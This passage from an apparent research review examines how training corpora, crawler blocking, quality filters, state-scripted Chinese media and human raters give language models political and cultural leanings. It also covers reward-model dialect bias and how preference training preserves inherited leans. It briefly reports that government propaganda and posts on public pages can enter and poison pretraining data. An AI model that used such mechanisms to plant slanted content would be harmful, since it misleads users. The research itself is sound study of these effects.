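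Developers therefore have less excuse for not knowing their models' leanings than the sceptic's case first suggests. A company may be unable to say exactly where its model stands, but it can find out which way the model leans by asking in a few hundred different ways, as a university group did with eight models. It can also do as Röttger and colleagues recommend, testing models in the ways people actually use them and limiting any claim to that setting. A company that wants to know whether its assistant slants briefings on rent control would learn more from reading several hundred of them than from any score on the Compass.

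## How the make-up of training text produces a skew

Pretraining brings a model's predictions closer to the frequencies in its corpus, so a view's influence depends on how often people write it down, not how many people hold it. A view that a small group publishes constantly, and that other sites copy, affects the model much more than a widely held view that few people write down.

In a hypothetical city of 1,000 adults, half support rent limits and half oppose them. Most residents write nothing about the issue, but each side produces 20 web pages. Ten of the opponents' pages appear in a newspaper that blocks crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. One of the supporters' pages is a tenants' group's statement, which 30 other sites repost with small changes. The crawler therefore collects 50 pages in favour and 10 against. A model that matched this corpus perfectly would continue a neutral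 opening with an argument for rent limits five times in six, although the city is evenly split. *AboutMe* (2024) lists removing duplicates among the usual steps in preparing a corpus. That step would delete exact copies of the statement but could miss the reworded ones.

### Who decides what goes in

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. A page enters a corpus only if its owner lets a crawler read it and it passes the developer's filters.

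Website owners can try to keep crawlers out with a paywall or by listing the ones they don't want in a file called robots.txt. Obeying the file is voluntary, though the main AI companies' crawlers have been found to obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Of the outlets rated politically neutral, 58% blocked the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Outlets with a good record for accuracy blocked it more often (55.4%) than those with a poor record (3.7%).

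Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at about 15,200 sites of all kinds, which earlier researchers had classified by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links. About 7% of strongly partisan sites on each side blocked the crawler, compared with 18.5% of sites with a mixed audience. On this broader measure, blocking removes moderate text and affects the two sides about equally, although from the earlier figures alone it might seem to push models to the right. The share of text from strongly partisan sites in FineWeb, an open English dataset made from Common Crawl, rose by 12% between 2020 and 2025, though they don't claim that blocking caused the rise.

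A developer can undo some of this by paying publishers for access. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other companies', which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. A developer could also give more weight to the moderate sources that remain.

Developers have more control over the mix of languages and the quality of the text. FineWeb keeps only English pages. *AboutMe* notes that developers also use automatic language detection to adjust the balance of multilingual corpora. If a developer includes only a little text in some language, one prolific publisher can supply much of it.

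Quality filters involve a more obvious judgment, because, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out, "high-quality" has no settled definition. The developer usually picks a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia or books, trains a small program to recognise text like it, and keeps the web pages that score well. Another method is to train a language model on the reference corpus and keep the pages it predicts easily. Both methods can throw out good writing of a kind the reference corpus lacks.

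For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), researchers rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on American school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher, although these differences explained only a small part of the variation. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, reports that scores from such filters don't match other signs of quality, such as factual accuracy or a Pulitzer Prize.

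A filter that selects for the way educated people write does not necessarily pass on their politics, so it may not explain why some models resemble graduates and high earners in surveys. On OpinionQA, davinci, a version of GPT-3 without the later feedback training, was slightly closer to low earners. This is weak evidence, because base models handle multiple-choice questions badly. The filter also makes the charge of imposition harder to assess. OpenAI chose it, presumably to get clean prose, and any opinions that came with the prose were a side effect that the company could have checked for.

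### Training on partisan text

The most direct way to test whether text changes a model's opinions is to train copies of the same model on different text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small open models from 2019. They continued pretraining on six collections of similar size, made up of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and the same three categories from the discussion site Reddit. They first removed hateful posts because they wanted to test the effect of respectable partisan text.

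They then gave the models the Political Compass Test without lettered options. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a free response, which another program classified.

Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. The largest change came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

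The experiment is causal, since only the added text differed between copies. The sizes of the changes are less trustworthy, because Kamal and colleagues later found that even non-political training text can move a model's score on this test. But scores usually moved toward the politics of the added text, which supports a political explanation. Feng and colleagues also found a difference that doesn't depend on the Compass. They trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, a task that doesn't ask for opinions, using the same examples for each. The version trained on left-wing Reddit text scored 1.8 points higher than the right-wing Reddit version on hate speech against Black people and 1.7 points lower on hate speech against white people, both small differences.

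### Comparing models with what they read

Feng and colleagues chose slanted text on purpose. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined whether the text developers actually use is slanted. They studied three small open models whose training data is public, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled documents from each dataset, leaving out parts devoted to code and mathematics, and had two language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

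| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
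| Dolci DPO | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Only about one in twenty documents in the pretraining datasets leaned left or right, and more of those leaned left. The true imbalance may be larger, because when Ceron and colleagues checked the sorting against human labels, they found that it missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. This imbalance is the best evidence so far for Meta's remark that the left lean of language models comes from the training data available online. The post-training data contained less political material, but its imbalance was even larger.

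When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only strongly partisan outlets, they found that the right supplied slightly more of the text in FineWeb's 2025 release than the left did. Left-leaning text could still be more common overall if much of it comes from sites that aren't hyperpartisan. Left-leaning documents in Ceron and colleagues' sample often dealt with subjects such as renewable energy, affordable housing and gender equality.

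Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models'. They scored the documents on each issue by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total. To find the models' positions, they took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, put each one in 72 ways, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The documents' and models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for OLMo 3 was already 0.91 or more before any post-training. Pythia's was lower (0.66) and not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable.

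As Ceron and colleagues say, this doesn't establish that the data caused the opinions. It also can't show that a model's opinions come from its particular corpus, because the four pretraining datasets had almost the same pattern of positions, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Falcon 2 would presumably match OLMo 3's corpus about as well as its own. The datasets' developers used different filters, which changed the strength of some positions but not their direction. A developer who picks one ordinary web filter over another is therefore probably not choosing the model's politics, though one who deliberately rebalanced the political documents might be.

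In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models' training corpora directly with public opinion. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Political scientists had already surveyed at least 1,500 Americans about each case. Xu, Santosh and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o and seven open models. They also searched five open corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how much each document supported the court's decision.

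The two versions of OLMo tested had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, and no significant correlation with the public, Democrats or Republicans. GPT-4o also correlated significantly more strongly with three of the corpora than with any of the human groups. Because two correlations can differ by chance, Xu and colleagues compared them using a test designed for correlations that share data. Llama 3 70B's correlations with the corpus RedPajama (0.53) and with Democrats (0.48) were not significantly different. One older model, T0, was significantly correlated only with the public as a whole, and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, was not significantly correlated with any of the corpora documented as its training data.

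These results are also correlations, and only the OLMo models are known to have been trained on the exact corpus they were compared with. GPT-4o's training text is secret, so its similarity to open corpora may mean only that web text is much the same everywhere. Llama 3 70B was both tested and used to rate the documents, so its own leanings might have biased its ratings, though they agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 80. If the finding holds, models reflect the views of the people who wrote their training text more closely than those of the public.

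### Text that a government wrote

In most of these corpora, the slant comes from many writers who never coordinated. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examines text that one institution coordinated. Its main case is China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight, Yang and colleagues had about 530,000 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They call both sets of articles state-coordinated media.

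They first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if they overlapped enough that human readers usually judged one to have copied from the other, or both from a third. Of roughly 190 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was higher, up to 24%, among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had picked up the wording as it spread around the web, and most contained only passages of it, which may be why CulturaX's removal of duplicates missed them.

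Companies don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorized state-coordinated media. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media and gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models produced the rest, or something very close to it, for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages no more often. This is good evidence that the models were trained on state-coordinated text. Neither this test nor the count in CulturaX shows that the text changed any answers.

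Waight and colleagues experimented on Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on scripted articles, on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics in the same years, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every version then got the same instruction training in English. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers about China were more favourable to the government than those of a model without the extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese prompts were judged more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

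Ordinary web pages and unscripted news also made the answers more favourable, but less than the scripts did. The comparison with unscripted news matters most because it separates the effect of the scripts from that of Chinese news in general. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a mixed system, and the one trained on scripts called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese.

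This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text, so only it can show that the text caused the slant. It does so for a small model, under conditions that favoured an effect. The scripted articles came near the end of training, when text has more influence, and the model had little prior training in Chinese, so few other sources could offset them. Waight and colleagues repeated the result on Llama 3.1 but acknowledge that they can't tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

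They next looked for the same pattern in commercial models, reasoning that a model draws more on Chinese text when prompted in Chinese. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about politics in both languages and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each had been written in. Nine research assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When language models judged the answers, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

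The pattern also appeared with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for help writing essays and other text for school or work. A favourable slant could therefore reach the people who read that text as well as the user.

Because the researchers controlled the language of the prompt, these two studies show that switching to Chinese changes the answers, but not why. Chinese writers may think better of their government than English-speaking writers do, even when they aren't following a script. Censorship also removes criticism that people would otherwise have published. Lim and Röttger found a similar shift on China-related issues in GPT-4o-mini, which could have the same explanations.

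The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so the country's own media supply much of the text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its national language favoured the government compared with the English answers. This trend did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so answers in those languages weren't simply more positive about everything.

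This comparison is correlational, and countries with a controlled press differ from the rest in many ways. In some of the freest countries, answers in the local language were less favourable than those in English. Part of the trend may therefore come from critical journalism in countries with a free press rather than propaganda elsewhere, which would be a less sinister effect of media freedom on models.

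Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive alone and argue that state influence is the explanation that best fits all six. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models is unknown, since nobody outside the companies can train one without the scripted text and compare. The models in the main tests are now old, though they repeated three of the studies on the newest models available at publication and got the same results.

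### Values that someone else chose

If Waight and colleagues are right, a chatbot can describe the Chinese government favourably because its training text includes passages that Chinese officials wrote to persuade people, even though nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic chose that view. The officials were probably thinking of newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional. The critics' worry about power without an author doesn't quite fit this case, since the Chinese government is the author of these passages.

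Government-scripted text most weakens the argument that models mirror society, because it expresses the views of the government that wrote it, and the same government stops people from publishing replies. The company is still excused because it didn't intend the skew, but this reassures users less than before, because a deliberate attempt to persuade has reached them with its source removed. Similarly, a newspaper that prints an unsigned press release as news hasn't written propaganda, but its readers would still expect it to have checked the release.

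Differences in funding make such influence more likely. State media don't depend on subscriptions, so they can leave their articles open to every crawler, while many independent outlets charge readers or block AI companies. People without their own media outlets may also be able to influence training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that material posted on public discussion pages can reach pretraining data.

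The same mechanism can be useful. Waight and colleagues also looked at childhood vaccination schedules, which health authorities publish in consistent wording, and found signs that these shape models' answers too. A parent who asks in their own language when a child's next vaccination is due would want the official answer. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by distrusting all government text. Blocking government websites would also achieve little in China's case, because most of the matching documents came from other sources. The developer could instead search its corpus for known scripts, as a university team did with CulturaX, and decide how much of that text to keep, which would make the resulting value the company's choice.

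## How the people who rate answers shape a model's values

A few dozen people can greatly change the behavior of a model pretrained on text written by millions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, by training the base model GPT-3 further on example answers and comparisons from about 40 contractors. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, yet raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

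### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI found the contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, so it tested candidates. It checked how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were good. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts for the researchers to grade, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. Someone whose idea of "sensitive" differed from the researchers' was therefore less likely to be hired.

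Only 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, and about three-quarters of them were under 35. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt reprint their nationalities as 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that OpenAI's tuned models resembled liberal, educated Americans, because OpinionQA includes only American groups and could not have detected a resemblance to Filipinos or Bangladeshis.

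Ouyang and colleagues write that the model reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not human values in general. OpenAI's customers also had some influence because they wrote most of the prompts, and the first people on the waiting list to become customers were OpenAI employees. The contractors who rated answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money OpenAI usually had only one of them judge each comparison, so the training data usually doesn't show where a second contractor would have chosen differently.

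### How a preference can pass for helpfulness

Few of InstructGPT's prompts were political. About 8% of the prompts in the comparison data asked for an opinion and about 1% for a moral judgment. The raters' values therefore had to shape the model mostly through judgments of quality, such as which of two texts was more helpful.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who values support might therefore choose the briefing about displaced tenants without thinking about politics, and a researcher who checked that choice would see only a sensible opinion about helpfulness.

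Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong one. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' reward scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer the tenants' briefing, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and its score is about 0.41 higher. The algorithm that trains the assistant on these scores also penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. If the training worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer y would be proportional to

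p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is the old probability, r(y) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the assistant originally wrote each briefing half the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it would end up writing the tenants' version 98% of the time. Even a 55% majority among the raters would produce it 88% of the time. Real training is less thorough, but this may help explain why OpenAI's tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option when real liberals disagreed with one another.

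Instructions to raters can also have unintended effects. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions, such as what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that it did so partly because they had told the contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty. Telling raters to reward compassion could plausibly tilt a briefing on rent control in a similar way.

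### Who rates answers now

Early rater pools were small. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares several, including one of 28 people for an early Anthropic assistant and one of 324 for a later project. Information about newer pools is scarce, at least for the datasets that outside researchers can use. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these datasets have little documentation of who rated the answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) still describes detailed demographic information as rare.

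The kinds of people who rate answers are better known. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), teaching material on survey methods, lists crowdworkers from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific, as well as researchers, students, and experts such as doctors and lawyers. Experts are expensive, so developers use them for specialised tasks. It also lists language models, which can compare two answers far more cheaply than a person.

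Using a model as the rater doesn't remove the human influence. Many open projects have used GPT-4 to judge answers, but GPT-4 learned from human feedback, so its judgments can pass on the preferences of people the new developer never hired. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares answers using a written list of principles, which shifts some of the influence to whoever writes the list. Outsiders can read a published list more easily than they can inspect thousands of ratings. But a principle such as "be fair" doesn't settle which of two briefings on rent control is fairer, so the model has much the same discretion as a human rater would.

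### Countries and dialects

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine small open models at different stages of training to see how post-training affects different groups. All were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 or Mistral. They used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered to measure how much closer each model's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people elsewhere. The table gives the results for Llama 2, in percentage points. A negative number means the model was closer to the other country.

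| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models showed similar changes, while the comparisons with Germany, Australia and Brazil hardly changed. Some of the apparent change may come from the test, because base models answer multiple-choice questions almost at random. Llama 2 may have seemed closer to Nigerians at first only because Nigerians' answers were more evenly spread. Human raters also can't explain all of the change, since three of the four chat models had learned from GPT-4's preferences instead.

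Ryan and colleagues found a larger effect on how well the models understood different kinds of English. They had the models guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. After supervised fine-tuning, one version of Mistral improved by 29.3 percentage points with Americans, 20.3 with Nigerians and 15.2 with Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training afterwards had much less effect, so the example answers seem to have mattered more here than the ratings. All three groups got a better model, but Americans benefited most, and probably no developer chose that outcome.

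Mire and colleagues tested how dialect affects reward models. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into African American Language using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 open reward models then picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that gave the PIN higher when the exchange was in African American Language.

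All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream English version of an answer, even when the prompt was in African American Language. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems, because speakers had rated one set of translation rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On text that people had written, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. It also isn't obvious whether an assistant should reply in the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

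### What a reward model's preferences can tell us

Reward models seem a convenient place to look for raters' values, since a researcher can use them to score any answer without worrying about refusals. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the answer options in OpinionQA, then converted the scores into percentages that could be compared with people's answers. Elle did the same with PRISM, a set of conversations that people had rated. Similarity to people's responses depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. For PRISM's raters as a whole, it ranged from 0.732 for one model to 0.930 for another.

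The models' rankings of the 60 groups on OpinionQA were more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strongest for income (0.91) and weak for ethnicity (0.30). The models best matched people who lived in the American South and had less formal education, nearly the opposite of the graduates whom OpenAI's tuned models resembled.

The conversion into percentages may account for some of this. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. A model that scores two options 1 and 2 therefore gives them 27% and 73%, while a model that scores them 10 and 20 gives them almost 0% and 100%. Both models rank the same option first, but the one with the smaller scores looks much less certain. It will also look more like any group whose answers are evenly spread, such as people on low incomes.

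Elle argues that the consistent order is what matters, because preference training uses only a reward model's ranking of answers. But two reward models can rank demographic groups in the same order and still prefer different answers, so the order of the groups doesn't show what an assistant would learn.

A preference in a reward model may also never reach the assistant. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used Starling, an open reward model trained on GPT-4's judgments, to score answers naming each of 181 countries. Starling's ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. But the assistant trained with Starling ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did. Ryan and colleagues think this is because such questions didn't come up in training, so the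 reward model couldn't change the assistant's answers to them. An audit of the reward model alone could therefore find a skew that users never see.

### Changing who counts

PRISM lets researchers study the raters directly. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. Most of them then talked with some of 21 commercial and open models about subjects they chose. They rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100, with no guidelines on what a good answer was. The raters were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

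The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and an open Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans. Claude 2 did worse in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, while the open model Zephyr did better. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

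Kirk and colleagues then had different groups choose a single model for everyone. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to be less satisfied with the result. The choices of a sample of 100 white Americans suited the population as a whole slightly better than those of a representative sample, but left non-white people worse off, which an overall average would have hidden. No choice pleased most people. Among Americans, even the most popular model won at most 45% of the time against three others.

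These comparisons are between finished models. Sana, Wu and Wells used PRISM's ratings to train new ones, so that they could change whose ratings counted. Their method borrows from sortition, the selection of people by lottery, which some countries use to form citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 raters they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They then trained small open Llama base models in four ways: on everyone's comparisons, on the panel's alone, on those of PRISM's own US sample of 230 people, and on everyone's with weights. The weighted training minimised

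(1/145) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

where πᵢ is the chance that the lottery would pick rater i, and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that rater's comparisons.

The comparison used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The table shows how often one version of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, beat another.

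| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Panel against all raters | 61.8% |
| Panel against PRISM's US sample | 57.6% |
| Weighted raters against all raters | 52.0% |

The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the advantage of weighting roughly doubled between the smallest and the largest. These results are good evidence that choosing different raters changes a model's behaviour, but it is less clear how much of the change came from making the raters more representative. The weighted method has the same goal as the panel method averaged over all possible panels, yet its advantage was far smaller. Part of the panel's success may therefore be due to the particular 145 people drawn, or to repeated training on fewer comparisons. Sana and colleagues tested whether the panel version had won only because training had changed it more. They shortened its training, and the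 order stayed the same. Unlike the version trained on all raters, the panel and weighted versions also gave each rater a fixed share of the influence, however many comparisons that person had made.

The principles also came from a panel meant to represent Americans, so the test favors models that reflect American values. The winning model might not suit a Swedish user any better than the others. Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States. The other 89, including 27 from Britain, matched Americans in age, religion and other characteristics but lived elsewhere, so their politics may differ from those of similar people in the United States.

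### Whether ratings express preferences at all

Choosing raters carefully helps little if the same person would rate the same answer differently another day. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges twice. In about 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

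These shifts in scoring may do less damage in training than they seem to. Sana and colleagues compared scores only within the same turn of a conversation, so a rater in a generous mood could raise every score without changing how the answers ranked. But the researchers counted even the smallest difference in scores as a preference, and many of those small differences could easily have gone the other way.

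In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were rather than comparing answers. Leaving out inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so including them made the combined verdicts more permissive. Developers often hope that errors will cancel out across many raters, but they won't if the errors mostly lean in the same direction.

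But consistency may not be the right test of a good rater. Someone who marks almost everything as extremely harmful has few chances to contradict themselves, which might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Removing inconsistent raters could then make a model more cautious without making it better reflect what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic and ideological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so even a representative panel would probably still include inconsistent raters.

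They accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and are mainly concerned with contested or unfamiliar questions of value. These are also the questions on which a company might want to claim that its model reflects people's preferences. It could test that claim fairly cheaply by having raters repeat a small set of comparisons with the answers in a different order.

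## Whether training for obedience removes inherited values

Suppose raters score an assistant's answers only on obedience, meaning whether each answer does what the user asked. Two briefings on rent control can do that equally well even if one favours tenants and the other favours landlords. The raters would give both the same score, so training on those scores would not make either more likely, and any lean the model already had would remain. Real raters care about other things too, and their ratings usually come after supervised fine-tuning, so only experiments can show whether inherited leans survive. Nearly all of those experiments use open models, because companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial ones.

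### How preference training changes the odds

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the formula given earlier for ideal preference training with the score multiplied by β, not divided by it. From an old probability p(y) and a score r(y), they get a new probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(β × r(y))

Here a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any two answers, the formula reduces to

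new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in scores)

Suppose the starting model writes three briefings that favour tenants for every one that favours landlords.

| β × (tenants' score − landlords' score) | New odds | Share of briefings favouring tenants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 to 1 | 83% |
| −0.5 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| −1.1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If raters are indifferent between the two briefings, the odds stay at 3 to 1 in favor of the tenants' briefing. A mild preference for tenants increases that lean, and an equally mild preference for landlords reduces it without removing it. To cancel the lean, the landlords' briefing has to score about 1.1 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 3.

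*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this happens even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. For example, if β is 1 and 60% of raters prefer the landlords' briefing, the difference in scores is −0.41 and the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so the trained model still favours tenants although most raters don't. A different measure of distance from the starting model wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would still depend on that model.

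But inherited leans aren't always hard to remove. If β is 10, equivalent to the common penalty of 0.1 in the earlier version, a 53% majority for landlords would cancel odds of 3 to 1. The formula therefore predicts that a lean will survive where raters are indifferent, but that a strongly weighted reward can overturn it if they prefer the other side.

Real training only approximates the formula, and the reward model's scores can fail to match what raters want. According to Lambert, most implementations in 2026 still penalise distance from an earlier version of the model, but some methods don't compare the model with an earlier version. The formula also leaves out supervised fine-tuning. The starting model has usually been through that stage, so its odds on rent control may already differ from the base model's.

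### Evidence that inherited values survive

The formula leaves out a possible influence on the scores besides the raters. Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model further, and the reward model can keep some of that model's leanings. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each one to score every word and word piece in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same comparisons.

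Across 54 prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The difference reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

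The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In further runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. The same number didn't close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

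This is good evidence that identical ratings can teach different values to different models. It is weaker evidence about politics, since preferring "Freedom" to "Love" doesn't imply a position on a political question such as rents. The small models in the training experiment had also already been through instruction training, so the argument that the values come from pretraining depends on the matching probabilities in the pretrained versions. A reward model's preference may also never reach the assistant, as happened with Starling's ranking of countries. When a preference does reach the assistant, the inherited lean enters the formula twice, through the starting probabilities and through the scores, and may persist despite ratings that would otherwise have cancelled it.

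Lerner and Yvon found even greater persistence when they measured perplexity on speeches in the European Parliament. Across the political groups, the perplexities of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama models and 0.97 for Gemma. Tuning made all the speeches harder to predict but left the order of the groups almost unchanged. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, perplexity rose from 17.7 to 20.4 for the social democrats and from 21.7 to 25.2 for members without a group.

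When a base model was worse at predicting a group's translated speeches, its tuned version tended to translate that group's speeches worse. Depending on the model, the correlation between the base model's perplexity and one measure of translation quality ranged from −0.64 to −0.95. A politician from a small party might get a clumsier translation because of the pretraining corpus, regardless of what the example writers and raters thought of the party. But perplexity measures fluency, not agreement with the speeches, so these results don't show that a tuned model keeps its base model's political opinions.

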